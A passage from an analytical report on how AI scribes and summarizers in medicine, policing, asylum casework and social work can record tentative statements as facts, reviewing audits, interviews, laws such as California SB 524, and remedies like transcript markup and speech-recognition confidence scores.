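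Software matched similar sentences in the two versions and searched the changed wording for 536 words and phrases. Three reviewers had labelled 386 of these as making a statement less certain ("likely", "maybe"), 46 as making it more certain ("definitely", "always") and 104 as neutral. If a clinician changed "the patient has viral infection" to "the patient likely has viral infection", the section moved one point toward uncertainty, and the reverse edit moved it one point toward certainty.

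In about 90% of the draft sections, clinicians made no edits that changed how certain the text sounded. Of the 6,568 sections where they did, 3,440 (52%) became less certain, 2,516 (38%) became more certain, and in 612 the changes cancelled out.

Zhou and colleagues didn't compare the drafts with the audio, so we can't conclude that the drafts had overclaimed. If a clinician adds "likely", the scribe may have dropped a "likely" that the clinician said aloud. But the clinician may also have said something definite and had second thoughts, or never voiced the doubt at all. The scribe inflated the certainty only in the first case.

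The word list is another problem. It has eight times as many terms for uncertainty as for certainty, so when clinicians add text, the software is much more likely to find an uncertainty term. In sections with a hedge before or after editing, the rewritten passages grew by 55%, from an average of 12.75 words to 19.8, while the number of hedges in them rose by 49%, from 6,990 to 10,381. The clinicians' wording was therefore no more densely hedged than the drafts, with about 53 hedges per thousand words after editing compared with 55 before.

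The list also includes words such as "or" and "if", which often have nothing to do with doubt about a diagnosis, as in "Call us if the pain gets worse". The scoring can miss real changes too. The most common swap, from "likely" to "possibly", happened 71 times and weakens a claim, but it would score zero because both words presumably count as one point of uncertainty.

Zhou and colleagues also left out sentences that clinicians had deleted or written from scratch, which greatly outnumbered the reworded ones. Their result therefore doesn't count corrections that clinicians made by deleting an overconfident sentence and writing a new one. The shift toward uncertainty appeared with both vendors but varied by specialty. Dermatologists' edits leaned most toward uncertainty, while urologists' and endocrinologists' edits leaned toward certainty on average.

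Interviews at the same university give more direct evidence that drafts overclaim. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians who used the scribe Abridge. One said, "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive". Another found that the scribe recorded a diagnosis as confirmed unless they said explicitly that the tests were meant to confirm it. Clinicians also reported that a draft might keep an earlier version of the patient's story unless somebody restated the correction for the record.

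These accounts describe the error this report covers, but they can't establish how often it happens. The interviewers had also shown the clinicians example edits, some of which adjusted the certainty of a diagnosis, and those examples may have prompted the clinicians to mention this error.

The interviews also show why an added hedge isn't always a correction. One specialist had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection in case the diagnosis proved wrong. If a doctor tells a patient that it isn't lupus and then signs a note that says "low suspicion", the note is less faithful to the conversation than a draft that kept the doctor's words, though it may describe the medical evidence better. Fidelity to the conversation and accuracy about the evidence are different goals for a clinical note, and a count of hedges doesn't show which one an edit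 served.

### Whether the signing clinician notices

In Great Britain, a scribe that summarizes consultations for a clinician to check doesn't count as a medical device. Fox and colleagues explain that the regulator decided this because the clinician checks the summary. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the people who use scribes responsible for checking notes before adding them to the record.

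Clinicians do catch some errors. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, doctors at a heart clinic describe finding the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had talked about their history of cancer. *For the Record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare (not the work on police transcripts with the same title), reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

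That is a big improvement, but speech recognition errors often produce obvious nonsense. The same heart clinic's scribe turned the name of a stomach medicine into the Dutch for "plant care". A cardiologist will probably notice that, as they would notice advice about chemotherapy, but "ECG performed" looks normal in a cardiology note.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) cite a less encouraging experiment in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper to their audit. Biro and others planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review them. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and they missed wrong statements about as often as omissions. However, these were messages rather than consultation notes, and the reviewers had no memory of a conversation to check them against.

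Clinicians who use a scribe were present at the consultation and know what they meant to say. This should help them check their own diagnoses, although a doctor who thinks pneumonia is the most likely explanation might accept "pneumonia" as shorthand. It helps less with the patient's doubts, because to restore the "I think" in "I think I took two tablets", the doctor has to remember hearing it, perhaps several patients later. Being present doesn't ensure that people catch errors, as some witnesses sign inaccurate police statements of their own interviews.

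None of these studies shows how often a signing clinician misses certainty inflation. Zhou and colleagues counted the hedges that clinicians changed, but not the ones they should have changed. Fox and colleagues examined only unedited drafts. In a pilot reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians checked 356 of their 7,545 AI-drafted notes for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias. A possibility written as a fact doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

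A better test would have clinicians review drafts of their own consultations at their normal speed, using drafts with known errors, including plans written as done and guesses written as facts. Fox and colleagues suggest such a study using the errors they have already verified. Their consultations used actors and scripts, though, so most of the reviewers would have no memory of the conversation.

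### What patients and official auditors have found

Several people told Healthwatch England, the statutory watchdog for patients, that they had noticed errors in their notes that a professional had missed. One of them, a healthcare worker, had a summary that contained a misdiagnosis. The service eventually corrected it and told them it was a typo. These accounts appear in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), which combines a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults with 44 stories that members of the public chose to send in.

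Another patient, who has a communication disability, wrote that the AI-generated notes weren't "my recollection of events or what I intended to say". This is harder to check than a wrong diagnosis, because when a patient's speech is difficult to follow, the clinician may misunderstand it in the same way the scribe did and see nothing wrong with the note.

The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes another case from the watchdog. A test result had read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the protective coating around nerves, but the scribe left out "null". Omitting that one word reversed the finding, which is a different error from overstating a tentative one.

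We can't estimate an error rate from the 44 stories, because people with a complaint are more likely to respond. One person did say that a letter to their GP was more accurate than earlier ones. The poll is representative, but it measures opinion. 69% of people polled said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the content. Nearly 90% of those with a recent appointment weren't aware of a scribe being used. A scribe may have been used for some of them anyway, and patients who don't know that software wrote the note have less reason to check it.

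The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) criticizes how the province chose its scribes. Evaluators found incorrect, invented or incomplete information in notes from most of the 20 vendors the province later approved. Nine of the systems invented information or suggested treatments that nobody had discussed, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* (2026).

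Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) explains that the test used only two simulated conversations. Two are enough to show that approval didn't guarantee accuracy, but far too few to estimate how often each product fails. The auditor's three kinds of inaccuracy also don't distinguish a treatment that the scribe made up from one that the doctor mentioned as a possibility, though these errors would need different fixes.

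### Automated checkers and missing facts

Because clinicians are short of time, vendors and hospitals often use a second language model to check each note against its transcript. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of such a checker on 495 pairs of notes they had built. In each pair, one note was complete and the other was identical except for a single error.

The checkers scored the flawed note below the complete one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact (ties count as half, and guessing would give 50%). In practice a checker sees one note at a time, which is harder. The best of the versions that gave a numerical score flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 6.5% of the complete ones. A Gemini model did better on single notes than the GPT model used in the main tests,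 but it still found added or altered content much more easily than missing facts.

Fox and colleagues think omissions are hard to detect because they leave no text for the model to examine. So they first list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both did much better than the ordinary checkers but still missed most omissions.

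The benchmark has no separate results for certainty, and a lost hedge could be either an altered claim or an omission. If a scribe turns "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia", a checker has some chance of spotting the change. But if a patient casts doubt on her own answer later in the conversation and the note omits that doubt, the recorded answer still matches part of the transcript perfectly.

Listing the facts first would help only if the list preserves the doubt. If the first step reduces "possibly pneumonia" to "patient has pneumonia", the note will pass the second step because it mentions pneumonia. Repetition causes a similar problem, since both of the new methods failed when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. A note with "possible pneumonia" in the history and "pneumonia" as the diagnosis might well pass too.

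### How clinicians' own notes compare

None of this shows that scribes are worse than the clinicians they replace. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors, and clinicians' notes are not a high standard. In a separate survey for Healthwatch England, about one in four adults had spotted errors in their NHS records, according to Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*.

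Clinicians also record uncertain statements as fact. For their benchmark, Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from the UK and US collections against the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 in the UK notes and 7.1 in the US ones. Missing facts were the most common kind, followed by outright errors and then uncertain statements that the clinician had made more certain. In one case, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis of a bruise.

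Comparing that 100% with the scribes' 31.3% doesn't show that the scribes are better, because the check on the clinicians' notes used a different procedure. The lenient review also found something to correct in nearly all the scribes' notes, and a short clinical note can leave out much of a conversation for good reasons.

The direct comparisons that Fox and colleagues cite favour the clinicians. In a vendor's own study, Palm and others found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same appointments. Reddy and others had 30 raters compare notes on five standard cases by 11 AI scribes and 18 people. The raters were not told which notes were which, and they scored the AI scribes lower on every aspect of quality. Neither result is specifically about certainty, so a clinician's note could be better overall and still state more guesses as facts.

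A fairer comparison could use existing notes, because Fox and colleagues ran the three scribes on the same consultations that the 98 clinician-written notes cover. Checking all 565 scribe notes cost only about $530 in model fees. Running the clinicians' notes through the same search, under both the strict and the lenient instruction, would show whether scribes or clinicians more often record a plan as done or a possibility as a fact.

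## AI-written records in policing, courts, asylum and social work

Police forces, the Home Office and local councils also use language models to turn interviews and meetings into official records. Medicine has audits that compare AI-written notes with what people said, but evaluations in these other fields have mostly measured time saved or users' opinions. No known evaluation in these fields measures how often a tentative or unclear statement became a firm one. The other evidence is an official instruction to pause, an interview study and a criminal allegation against one officer.

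### Court statements in England and Wales

In 2026 Alex Murray, head of Police.AI, a new national centre for AI in policing, said he had stepped in to stop some forces in England and Wales from using AI to draft court statements. "We need to slow it down a bit," he said. Several forces had started using commercial tools before anyone had fully assessed them, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*, which cites the Financial Times. AI Directory, a website that lists AI products, says the tools helped turn interviews into statements.

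Murray reportedly objected that nobody had properly assessed the tools, so this official intervention does not establish that the statements contained errors. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (25 August 2026) adds that a defence lawyer may ask what an officer gave the AI, what it produced, and whether anyone checked each claim against the original evidence. The article does not mention an end to the pause.

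There is a good argument for eventually letting software draft witness statements. The statements officers write themselves often contain errors, and there is usually no recording to check them against. Software needs a recording of the interview to draft a statement, so a force that kept those recordings could routinely check its statements against them.

Police have already relied on at least one claim that a model invented. West Midlands Police were preparing material on a proposed ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters at a match in November 2025, and used information from Microsoft Copilot about disorder at an earlier match that never took place. Copilot was supplying background information, not summarizing an interview, so the incident is poor evidence about how models treat a witness's doubts, but it does show that the people responsible for checking such material can miss a plausible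 invention.

The Derbyshire case is different because it concerns what an officer allegedly told a model to write. On 15 June 2026, Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* reported that the county's police force had opened a criminal investigation into an allegation that an officer perverted the course of justice by using AI to create evidential material in several cases. Unnamed sources in Irish Legal News' *Police officer suspended after allegedly using AI to bias evidence* said the material included victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors, and that the detective had worded his chatbot prompts to get the outcomes he wanted. By late August, several rape convictions were under review, but prosecutors had brought no charges.

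This is a single, unproven allegation. If it is true, the chatbot did what the detective asked, and even a model that always summarized accurately when asked to could have produced the same documents. A saved record of his prompts would help more against that kind of misconduct than a more faithful model would. The case can't show how often a model strengthens a claim when an officer asks for an accurate summary.

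Police.AI is also developing tools to prepare and check case files, with pilots in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027. One aim is to speed up charging decisions. A prosecutor deciding whether to charge someone has to judge how strong the evidence is, often from a summary. If a witness said "I think it was Danny" and the summary reads "She identified Danny", the case looks stronger than it is. The prosecutor might still ask for the recording, but nothing in the summary would show that the witness was unsure.

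Errors can also spread within the police. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues) describes a workshop in November 2025 where police, officials, academics and companies tried out language models on four policing tasks. In one, an officer taking over an investigation asks a chatbot to summarize the case. A participant warned that a mistake that survives the handover "is just going to persist". Another said that the wrong 5% of a transcript could be "the difference between a confession and something innocuous". These are participants' judgements, not error rates. *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes* (May and Milne) says that nobody yet knows whether errors get worse as information passes through several AI tools in an investigation.

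### How Draft One writes a police report

The best-documented police tool is Draft One, which the American company Axon sells to police departments. It writes a first draft of an officer's report from the audio of a body-worn camera. Two sources explain how this works. One is a 2025 investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports. The other is a paper by Axon staff and university researchers, Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*, which describes Axon's system without using the product's name. The main steps are:

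1. Speech recognition software transcribes the audio.
2. A language model writes a narrative from the transcript, without using the video.
3. Where the report needs something that the transcript lacks, the model leaves a placeholder marked "INSERT".
4. The officer deals with the placeholders, corrects the rest, and signs to confirm having reviewed it.

Officers also enter the type of incident and the severity of any charge, but Kulkarni and colleagues say the model never receives these details, to keep it from drawing conclusions about the suspect. This is a sensible precaution against the slant that a list of "points to prove" could give Haworth's transcribers.

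The placeholders are useful for facts that nobody said aloud, such as what an officer saw, but less so for doubtful speech, because the model has to detect that something is missing. Suppose the missing-car witness gave her answer to an officer wearing a camera. If the transcript showed a gap in place of the inaudible verb, the model might leave a placeholder. But if the speech recogniser had filled in "took", the transcript would read normally and nothing in it would prompt the model to leave one.

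EFF similarly asks whether Draft One could record "yeah" as agreement or a confession when the person only meant that they were listening. EFF doesn't report a case where this happened. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that when people talk at once, the transcript can attribute one speaker's words to another.

Placeholders can lead officers to record details they aren't sure of. In the system that Kulkarni and colleagues describe, officers can't continue until they have edited every placeholder. This is meant to make them read the draft, but an officer who doesn't remember how far away the witness was standing may feel pressure to enter a distance. EFF says that officers can also delete the placeholders. Axon told one police department that a bug had let officers bypass the safeguards on at least three occasions.

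The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, also worries that reading the software's draft could contaminate an officer's memory. Officers sign to say that the report matches their own recollection, but only after they have read the draft. This resembles the priming in Fraser's experiments, though those tested people listening to a recording, not officers remembering an incident. In an earlier white paper, the ACLU (2024) warned that unclear camera audio could add transcription errors to the language model's own errors.

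### What the tests of Draft One measured

Axon's own evaluation, by Kulkarni and colleagues, was favourable. Officers gave the drafts an average rating of 4.46 out of 5 and estimated that the system saved them about 22 minutes per report, or 42% of the usual writing time. In a blind comparison, 24 experts rated 113 pairs of reports, with one report in each pair written with the system and one without. The assisted reports scored higher for terminology (4.20 compared with 3.97) and coherence (4.05 compared with 3.75). Scores for completeness, neutrality and objectivity were about the same.

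Those five qualities do not include faithfulness to the recording. A report that states a guess as fact may well be more coherent than one that presents it as a guess, so it could score higher on this test.

Independent studies have been less favourable. In *No Man's Hand* (2024), Adams and colleagues ran a preregistered randomised trial of Draft One and found that officers didn't write reports any faster. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also found no significant time saving in their own trial, according to EFF. The department's deputy chief noted that the software has no access to anything an officer saw but didn't mention. These results don't rule out time savings elsewhere, but they are a reason to treat officers' own estimates cautiously.

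In a later study that the ACLU describes, 92 senior officers with an average of 22 years' experience approving reports reviewed 80 reports. Twenty were written with Draft One, and the reviewers couldn't tell which. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038), an estimated drop equivalent to moving a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th.

That result is weaker evidence of inaccuracy than it sounds. The reviewers judged how accurate the reports seemed, and the ACLU doesn't mention any check against the camera footage. Accuracy was also one of five qualities they rated. If AI affected none of them and the ratings were independent, there would still be about an 18% chance of at least one result that strong. The overall quality score showed no reliable difference.

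Checking whether a report is faithful requires comparing it with the recording. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, did this for experimental systems that analyse both sound and video, using 118 minutes of published body-camera footage from 16 UK forces. The recordings didn't support 13.6% of the events reported by the system that did best overall. That system also attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker, an error that could result in an officer's words being recorded as a suspect's.

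No police force has used this system, and it works differently from Draft One. The 27 recordings came mostly from news outlets and over-represent serious incidents, so the rates may not apply to routine police work. Mustafa and Husain also counted unsupported events rather than dropped hedges. But researchers could apply their method to Draft One, since its reports come from recordings that police already hold.

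Prosecutors who receive a police report may not watch the body-camera footage. Mustafa and Husain cite a year-long trial of body-worn cameras in London in which officers said that prosecutors and other investigators often could not view the recordings. Suppose a man tells an officer, "I might have pushed past him, I don't know", and the report reads "He stated that he pushed the victim." The report's version looks like an admission of assault and could affect the charge, the plea he is offered and the questions he faces at trial.

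### Who can see the first draft

If a report contains an overstatement like that, it matters whether the software or the officer introduced it. EFF found that this was often impossible to tell because Draft One didn't keep its draft after the officer copied the text into the department's records system and closed the window.

An Axon product manager said at a public event that the company deliberately doesn't save the original AI drafts, because it didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers. Another Axon representative compared this to officers not having to save every version of a report they write in a word processor. The comparison is weak, since a word processor doesn't write the first version. Axon (2025) also describes analysing officers' edits to drafts and keeping the findings indefinitely, with personal details removed. Such data could show whether officers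 mostly add or remove hedges, as researchers have tried to establish for clinicians.

Axon also plans to have Draft One learn from those edits. According to Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case*, the software would learn each department's preferences for terminology and formatting, which should save officers some editing. But if officers in a department routinely shortened "she said she thought" to "she said", the software might learn to do the same, unless Axon treats changes in certainty differently from changes in style.

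California now requires police to keep the evidence. Its governor signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, as Police1 reports. It has four main requirements:

- Each page of a report written with AI must disclose this. BillTrack50 gives the wording as "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence".
- The officer who prepared the report must sign it.
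- The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report.
- The software must keep an audit trail of who used it, who made changes and which footage it drew on.

In *SB 524 creates recordkeeping requirements for AI assisted police reports*, the law firm LCW tells police agencies to keep all drafts. However, according to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments limited some provisions to "first drafts", and EFF also describes a duty to keep the first draft. LCW and the legislative analysis agree that an AI draft doesn't count as the officer's statement.

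Kate Chatfield, director of the public defenders' association that sponsored the bill, said in a California State Senate press release that too often "police narratives become the default truth". A defence lawyer who has the first draft can find out whether the software or the officer changed "might have pushed" to "pushed". But the draft won't show that the speech recogniser was unsure about a word, so the lawyer would still need the recording.

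Utah's legal position is less clear. In its 2025 investigation, EFF said a Utah bill on disclosing AI-written reports was still under consideration, but a later EFF article listed Utah among the states passing laws on the technology. Police1 called California the first state to require disclosure. EFF mentioned disclosure when describing the Utah bill, but not keeping drafts, so the bill may offer a defence lawyer much less than California's law.

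Some prosecutors have gone further than legislators. The prosecuting office for King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police it wouldn't accept narratives written with AI, though it hoped the products would become reliable enough. Like the pause in England and Wales, this was a precaution, not the result of a published test.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office has published an evaluation of its Asylum Case Summarisation tool, but it measured speed and decision quality more than the accuracy of the summaries. The tool condenses transcripts of interviews with people seeking asylum in the UK, which can run to 50 pages or more. The evaluation, *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), describes two eight-week pilots in 2024. In the first, 60 caseworkers used the tool, and in the second, 45 did. Each pilot had a comparison group of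 15 who worked without it.

Caseworkers with summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less on average reviewing transcripts, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49. Some said they saved little time because the summaries lacked references to the transcript, which made it harder to find the passage behind a claim.

Technical specialists checked all the summaries before caseworkers saw them and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the caseworkers tested only the remaining 91%. The evaluation doesn't sort the errors by type or give an example of a summary turning an applicant's doubt into fact, so it's unclear whether any did. The 23-minute saving also excludes the specialists' time, so the total saving would be smaller if the Home Office kept this check. Without it, more errors would reach caseworkers.

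Even after this filtering, 23% of users, probably six people since the survey had only 26 usable responses, weren't fully confident in the summaries. The Home Office reviewed a sample of decisions and found similar quality in both groups, and no caseworker said in interviews that the summaries had influenced their decisions. These findings are mildly reassuring, but the evaluation doesn't give the size of the sample, and people don't always notice what has influenced them.

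Sources disagree about whether the tool is in use. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a campaign briefing that calls for the tool's suspension, says the Home Office rolled it out in April 2026. But a ministerial answer from that spring, on the website Parallel Parliament, says it was not yet operational. When an MP asked in April how the department would keep inaccurate summaries from reaching caseworkers, the Home Office minister responsible stressed that the tool is only an aid and that caseworkers can't use it to decide a claim (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

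Even if that is true, a summary could still cause harm, because caseworkers have to judge whether an applicant is credible, often with little evidence beyond the applicant's own account. Suppose an applicant says that soldiers came to the house "maybe three times, I wasn't counting", and the summary reads "Soldiers visited three times." If the applicant later mentions four visits, the summary makes it look as if the story has changed. The caseworker would have to go back to the transcript to see that the first number was an estimate.

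Alsherif and Deen say caseworkers don't have to check summaries against the source, and that applicants aren't told about the tool and can't see or correct its summaries of their interviews. A witness in a police case can at least read the statement before signing it, though witnesses often miss errors. In March 2026 the Open Rights Group published a legal opinion that the tool may breach duties of fairness, data protection and equality, according to the immigration law site EIN. The opinion concerns the process and is not evidence of how often the summaries are wrong.

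### Social workers' records

The main evidence from social work is *Scribe and Prejudice*, an interview study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews in 2025, mostly with social workers who had used AI transcription tools, across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland (CASCAIDr, 2026). The tools record a conversation and generate case notes or other official documents from it.

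Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, presented the findings in the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*. Most interviewees said the tools saved them time, but the savings ranged from a couple of minutes here and there to half the time they spent on documents. Some said they could finish work on time for the first time in years. Others found it easier to pay attention to children and families because they no longer had to take notes.

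Several interviewees had also found invented text. The most serious example was a statement that someone had symptoms of suicidal ideation, which nobody had discussed. The social worker noticed and removed it. Other drafts got names wrong, or included details about the weather and pets when the important matter was a child's distress at their parents' arguments. Bruff's account includes no clear case of a tentative remark becoming a firm one.

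Interviewees checked their drafts differently. Some went through line by line and saved no time, while others spent about two minutes looking for obvious mistakes. None of them thought errors were getting into their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' work. They can't all be right about their own records unless those errors came only from people the researchers didn't interview. A two-minute check might well catch a false mention of suicide but miss that the draft had dropped a "maybe".

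Bruff said it was difficult to know how often errors occur because councils' evaluations tend to focus on efficiency. The study, based on 39 interviews, can identify kinds of error but not their frequency. Imogen Parker, also of the institute, writes in *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026) that the tools could give social workers much more time with people, but that poorly reviewed output could have serious consequences.

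Social workers use these records to decide whether a child is at risk, and rely on them when taking over a colleague's case. A boy might say of his mother, "She was maybe a bit drunk, I don't know, she was tired." If the case note reads "Mother was drunk while caring for him", the next social worker may treat it as an established incident. A second such note may make it look like part of a pattern. Courts also use care records when deciding where a child should live, and Bruff asked how much weight judges should give to records that contain AI errors.

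Agencies have reached different conclusions about the risk. Some councils in the study banned the tools for statutory work (duties required by law), while others encouraged their use. Some police forces had banned them from meetings between police, social workers and children because of concerns about accuracy.

Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services for Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, gave a much more positive account in the same webinar. His council uses Magic Notes, and staff in its pilot reported saving up to nine hours a week on average. Before the pilot, children's social workers worked about nine unpaid hours a week. He said records had become more detailed and accurate, and that staff must edit every note and take responsibility for it.

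Morgan compared the tool to a Dictaphone with a typist built in and said the council doesn't ask it to analyse data. But he also described it recording an hour's meeting and producing a list of actions, which involves interpreting what people agreed to do. If someone says "I could ring the school", a typist would record those words, but a tool that lists "Ring school" as an action turns the offer into a commitment.

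His case for the tool is still serious. A social worker writing notes from memory at the end of a long day will also forget hedges and simplify what people said, and none of these studies compared such notes with AI drafts of the same conversations. Dumfries and Galloway plans to repeat its staff time study after a year of using Magic Notes. This could confirm the hours saved, but the council would have to compare a sample of notes with the recordings to find out whether the notes had become more accurate.

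## Ways to carry uncertainty into the written record

Comparing notes with recordings would show a council how often its software records a guess as fact, but it wouldn't prevent the error. Doubt can disappear when software transcribes the audio, picks out the claims or writes the final text, and a remedy at one stage can't restore what an earlier stage lost. Researchers have tested several ways of detecting doubtful words in transcripts, but most remedies for the later stages are still proposals.

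### Marking what nobody could hear

The simplest remedy is to give every mark in a transcript one meaning. In the police force that Haworth and her colleagues studied, a row of dots had four. The team had hoped to publish standards that forces could adopt, but *For the Record* explains that their experiments on readers made standardisation look harder than they had expected. Those experiments concerned how people interpret features such as pauses. Inaudible words seem more straightforward, so a force could reasonably start with a set like this:

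| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| [inaudible: 1 word] | Someone spoke, but the transcriber can't make out the word |
| [took?] | This is the transcriber's best guess |
| [took / moved] | Both words fit the sound about equally well |
| [overlap] | Two or more people are speaking at once |
| [speaker unknown] | The words are clear, but it is unclear who said them |

This set is only a suggestion, and it would need testing on both readers and summarizers.

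A human transcriber can type "inaudible", but software must first detect that the audio is unclear. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* argues that a plausible sentence written over silence is worse than an error message, because no later step can detect that it is false. *Whisper-Aware LLM* showed that training can help. Its recogniser learned to detect uncertain signals and rarely wrote text for noise. But an empty transcript can look like silence, so the system would still have to mark any sound it detected but couldn't transcribe.

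Transcription software can also miss quiet speech. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a test of live dictation software, found that four systems left out 26–32% of whispered words, while the others left out at most 3%. For one of the four, Qwen, most of the loss came from a separate program that detected speech in the audio. Relaxing that program's settings cut the missing words from 32.2% to 5.7%, and the system still wrote nothing during silence. A witness may well lower her voice for what she least wants to say, so a police force should test its settings on quiet speech.

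For overlapping speech, the safest default is to mark the overlap and leave the speaker open, since software so often names the wrong person.

### How a recogniser scores its words

Many speech recognisers calculate a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each word. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, describe the usual method. At each step, the recogniser gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and a formula called softmax converts the raw scores into probabilities:

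confidence in a token = e^(its raw score) ÷ the sum of e^(raw score) for all tokens

A word's confidence is then usually some combination of its tokens' probabilities. Jia and Van hamme use the average, which can hide a near tie.

Suppose a witness says either "I can't see him" or "I can see him", and the recogniser splits "can't" into two tokens, "can" and "'t". (All the numbers here are invented.) Its confidence in "can" is 0.98. For the next token, "'t" has a raw score of 2.08, and the best alternative, which would leave the word as "can", has 2.00. Ignoring all other tokens, the confidence in "'t" is:

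e^2.08 ÷ (e^2.08 + e^2.00) = 8.00 ÷ (8.00 + 7.39) = 0.52

The average for "can't" is (0.98 + 0.52) ÷ 2 = 0.75. If the software highlights words that score below 0.7, it won't highlight this one, even though the opposite meaning was almost as probable. Multiplying the two probabilities would give 0.51 and trigger the highlight.

A speech recognizer's confidence score doesn't measure how sure the speaker was. If a witness clearly says "I think it was Danny", every word could score 0.99, including "think", while "definitely" might score 0.4 if she mumbles "It was definitely Danny". A summarizer that wrote firm sentences wherever the scores were high would state her guess as fact.

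### How well the scores predict mistakes

If a recogniser's scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the words that score 0.8 are correct. Researchers test this by grouping words with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share of its words that are correct. On clean audiobook recordings, Jia and Van hamme found an average gap of 1.7 percentage points for ordinary softmax scores, but 17.9 points in the worst group. On dinner party recordings, the average gap was 10.8 points and the worst was 23.6.

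They then trained a very small model to produce better scores from the raw scores and each chosen token's rank among its competitors. This reduced the dinner-party gaps to 3.4 points on average and 7.5 at worst. However, the model uses only the winning transcript, so its scores don't reflect whether a different transcript scored almost as well. It also needs training on similar recordings. When they trained it on audiobooks and tested it on recordings by volunteers, the average gap was 18.6 points. Words the recogniser left out have no score, so the researchers excluded them.

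Noise makes high confidence scores less trustworthy. In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) added speech-like noise to recordings and ran them through Whisper. In the noisiest range, 11.1% of all tokens were wrong but had a confidence of at least 0.7. They trained a second model to lower the scores of tokens that were probably overconfident, which reduced the figure to 6.6%. This didn't correct the words, but software would have a better chance of flagging them.

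Whisper's built-in warning signs are poor at detecting invented text. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) tested all three: how probable the words were, how repetitive they were, and how likely it was that nobody had spoken. Together they scored 23.6% on F1, which combines the share of inventions a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are right. A detector that used Whisper's internal activity scored 65.5% and didn't need a correct transcript for comparison. But 12% of the inventions escaped all three kinds of detector the team compared, and almost all of those were single words such as "was", so an invented "yeah" may be just as hard to detect.

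The right confidence threshold may also differ between witnesses. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) found that confidence scores varied with the speaker's emotion, the length of the utterance and the recogniser, so a threshold chosen using calm speech may not suit a frightened witness.

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested whether confidence scores help people correct transcripts. They first ran nine speech recognisers on 90 English recordings and flagged every word whose score fell below a threshold. Even with the best threshold for each transcript, which nobody could know in advance, only 41–55% of the flagged words were wrong, and the flags caught 36–64% of the errors. At Whisper's average rates, a transcript with 80 wrong words would have about 90 flags.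 About 43 of the wrong words would be flagged, and the other 37 would not.

In the second part of the study, 36 German speakers corrected transcripts with no highlighting, a little or a lot. They reduced the word error rate by 47%, 48% and 45%, and the differences weren't significant. Of the 16 who commented on the highlighting, ten found it irritating and seven said they had started to ignore it. But participants had to correct the text as the audio played and couldn't replay any of it. Highlights are probably most useful for showing someone which few seconds to replay, which this experiment didn't test. Kuhn and colleagues doubt that highlighting would help with that either, because the flags are so inaccurate.

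### Passing on the alternatives

A summarizer that receives only "I can't see him" cannot take into account that the speech recognizer rated "can" almost as probable. In *Towards ASR Robust Spoken Language Understanding Through In-Context Learning*, Everson, Gu and colleagues (2024) included alternative words in the transcripts of spoken questions, as in "did denver game|gain", and asked language models to answer the questions about a written passage. They got the best results when they kept only alternatives with a probability of at least 0.3.

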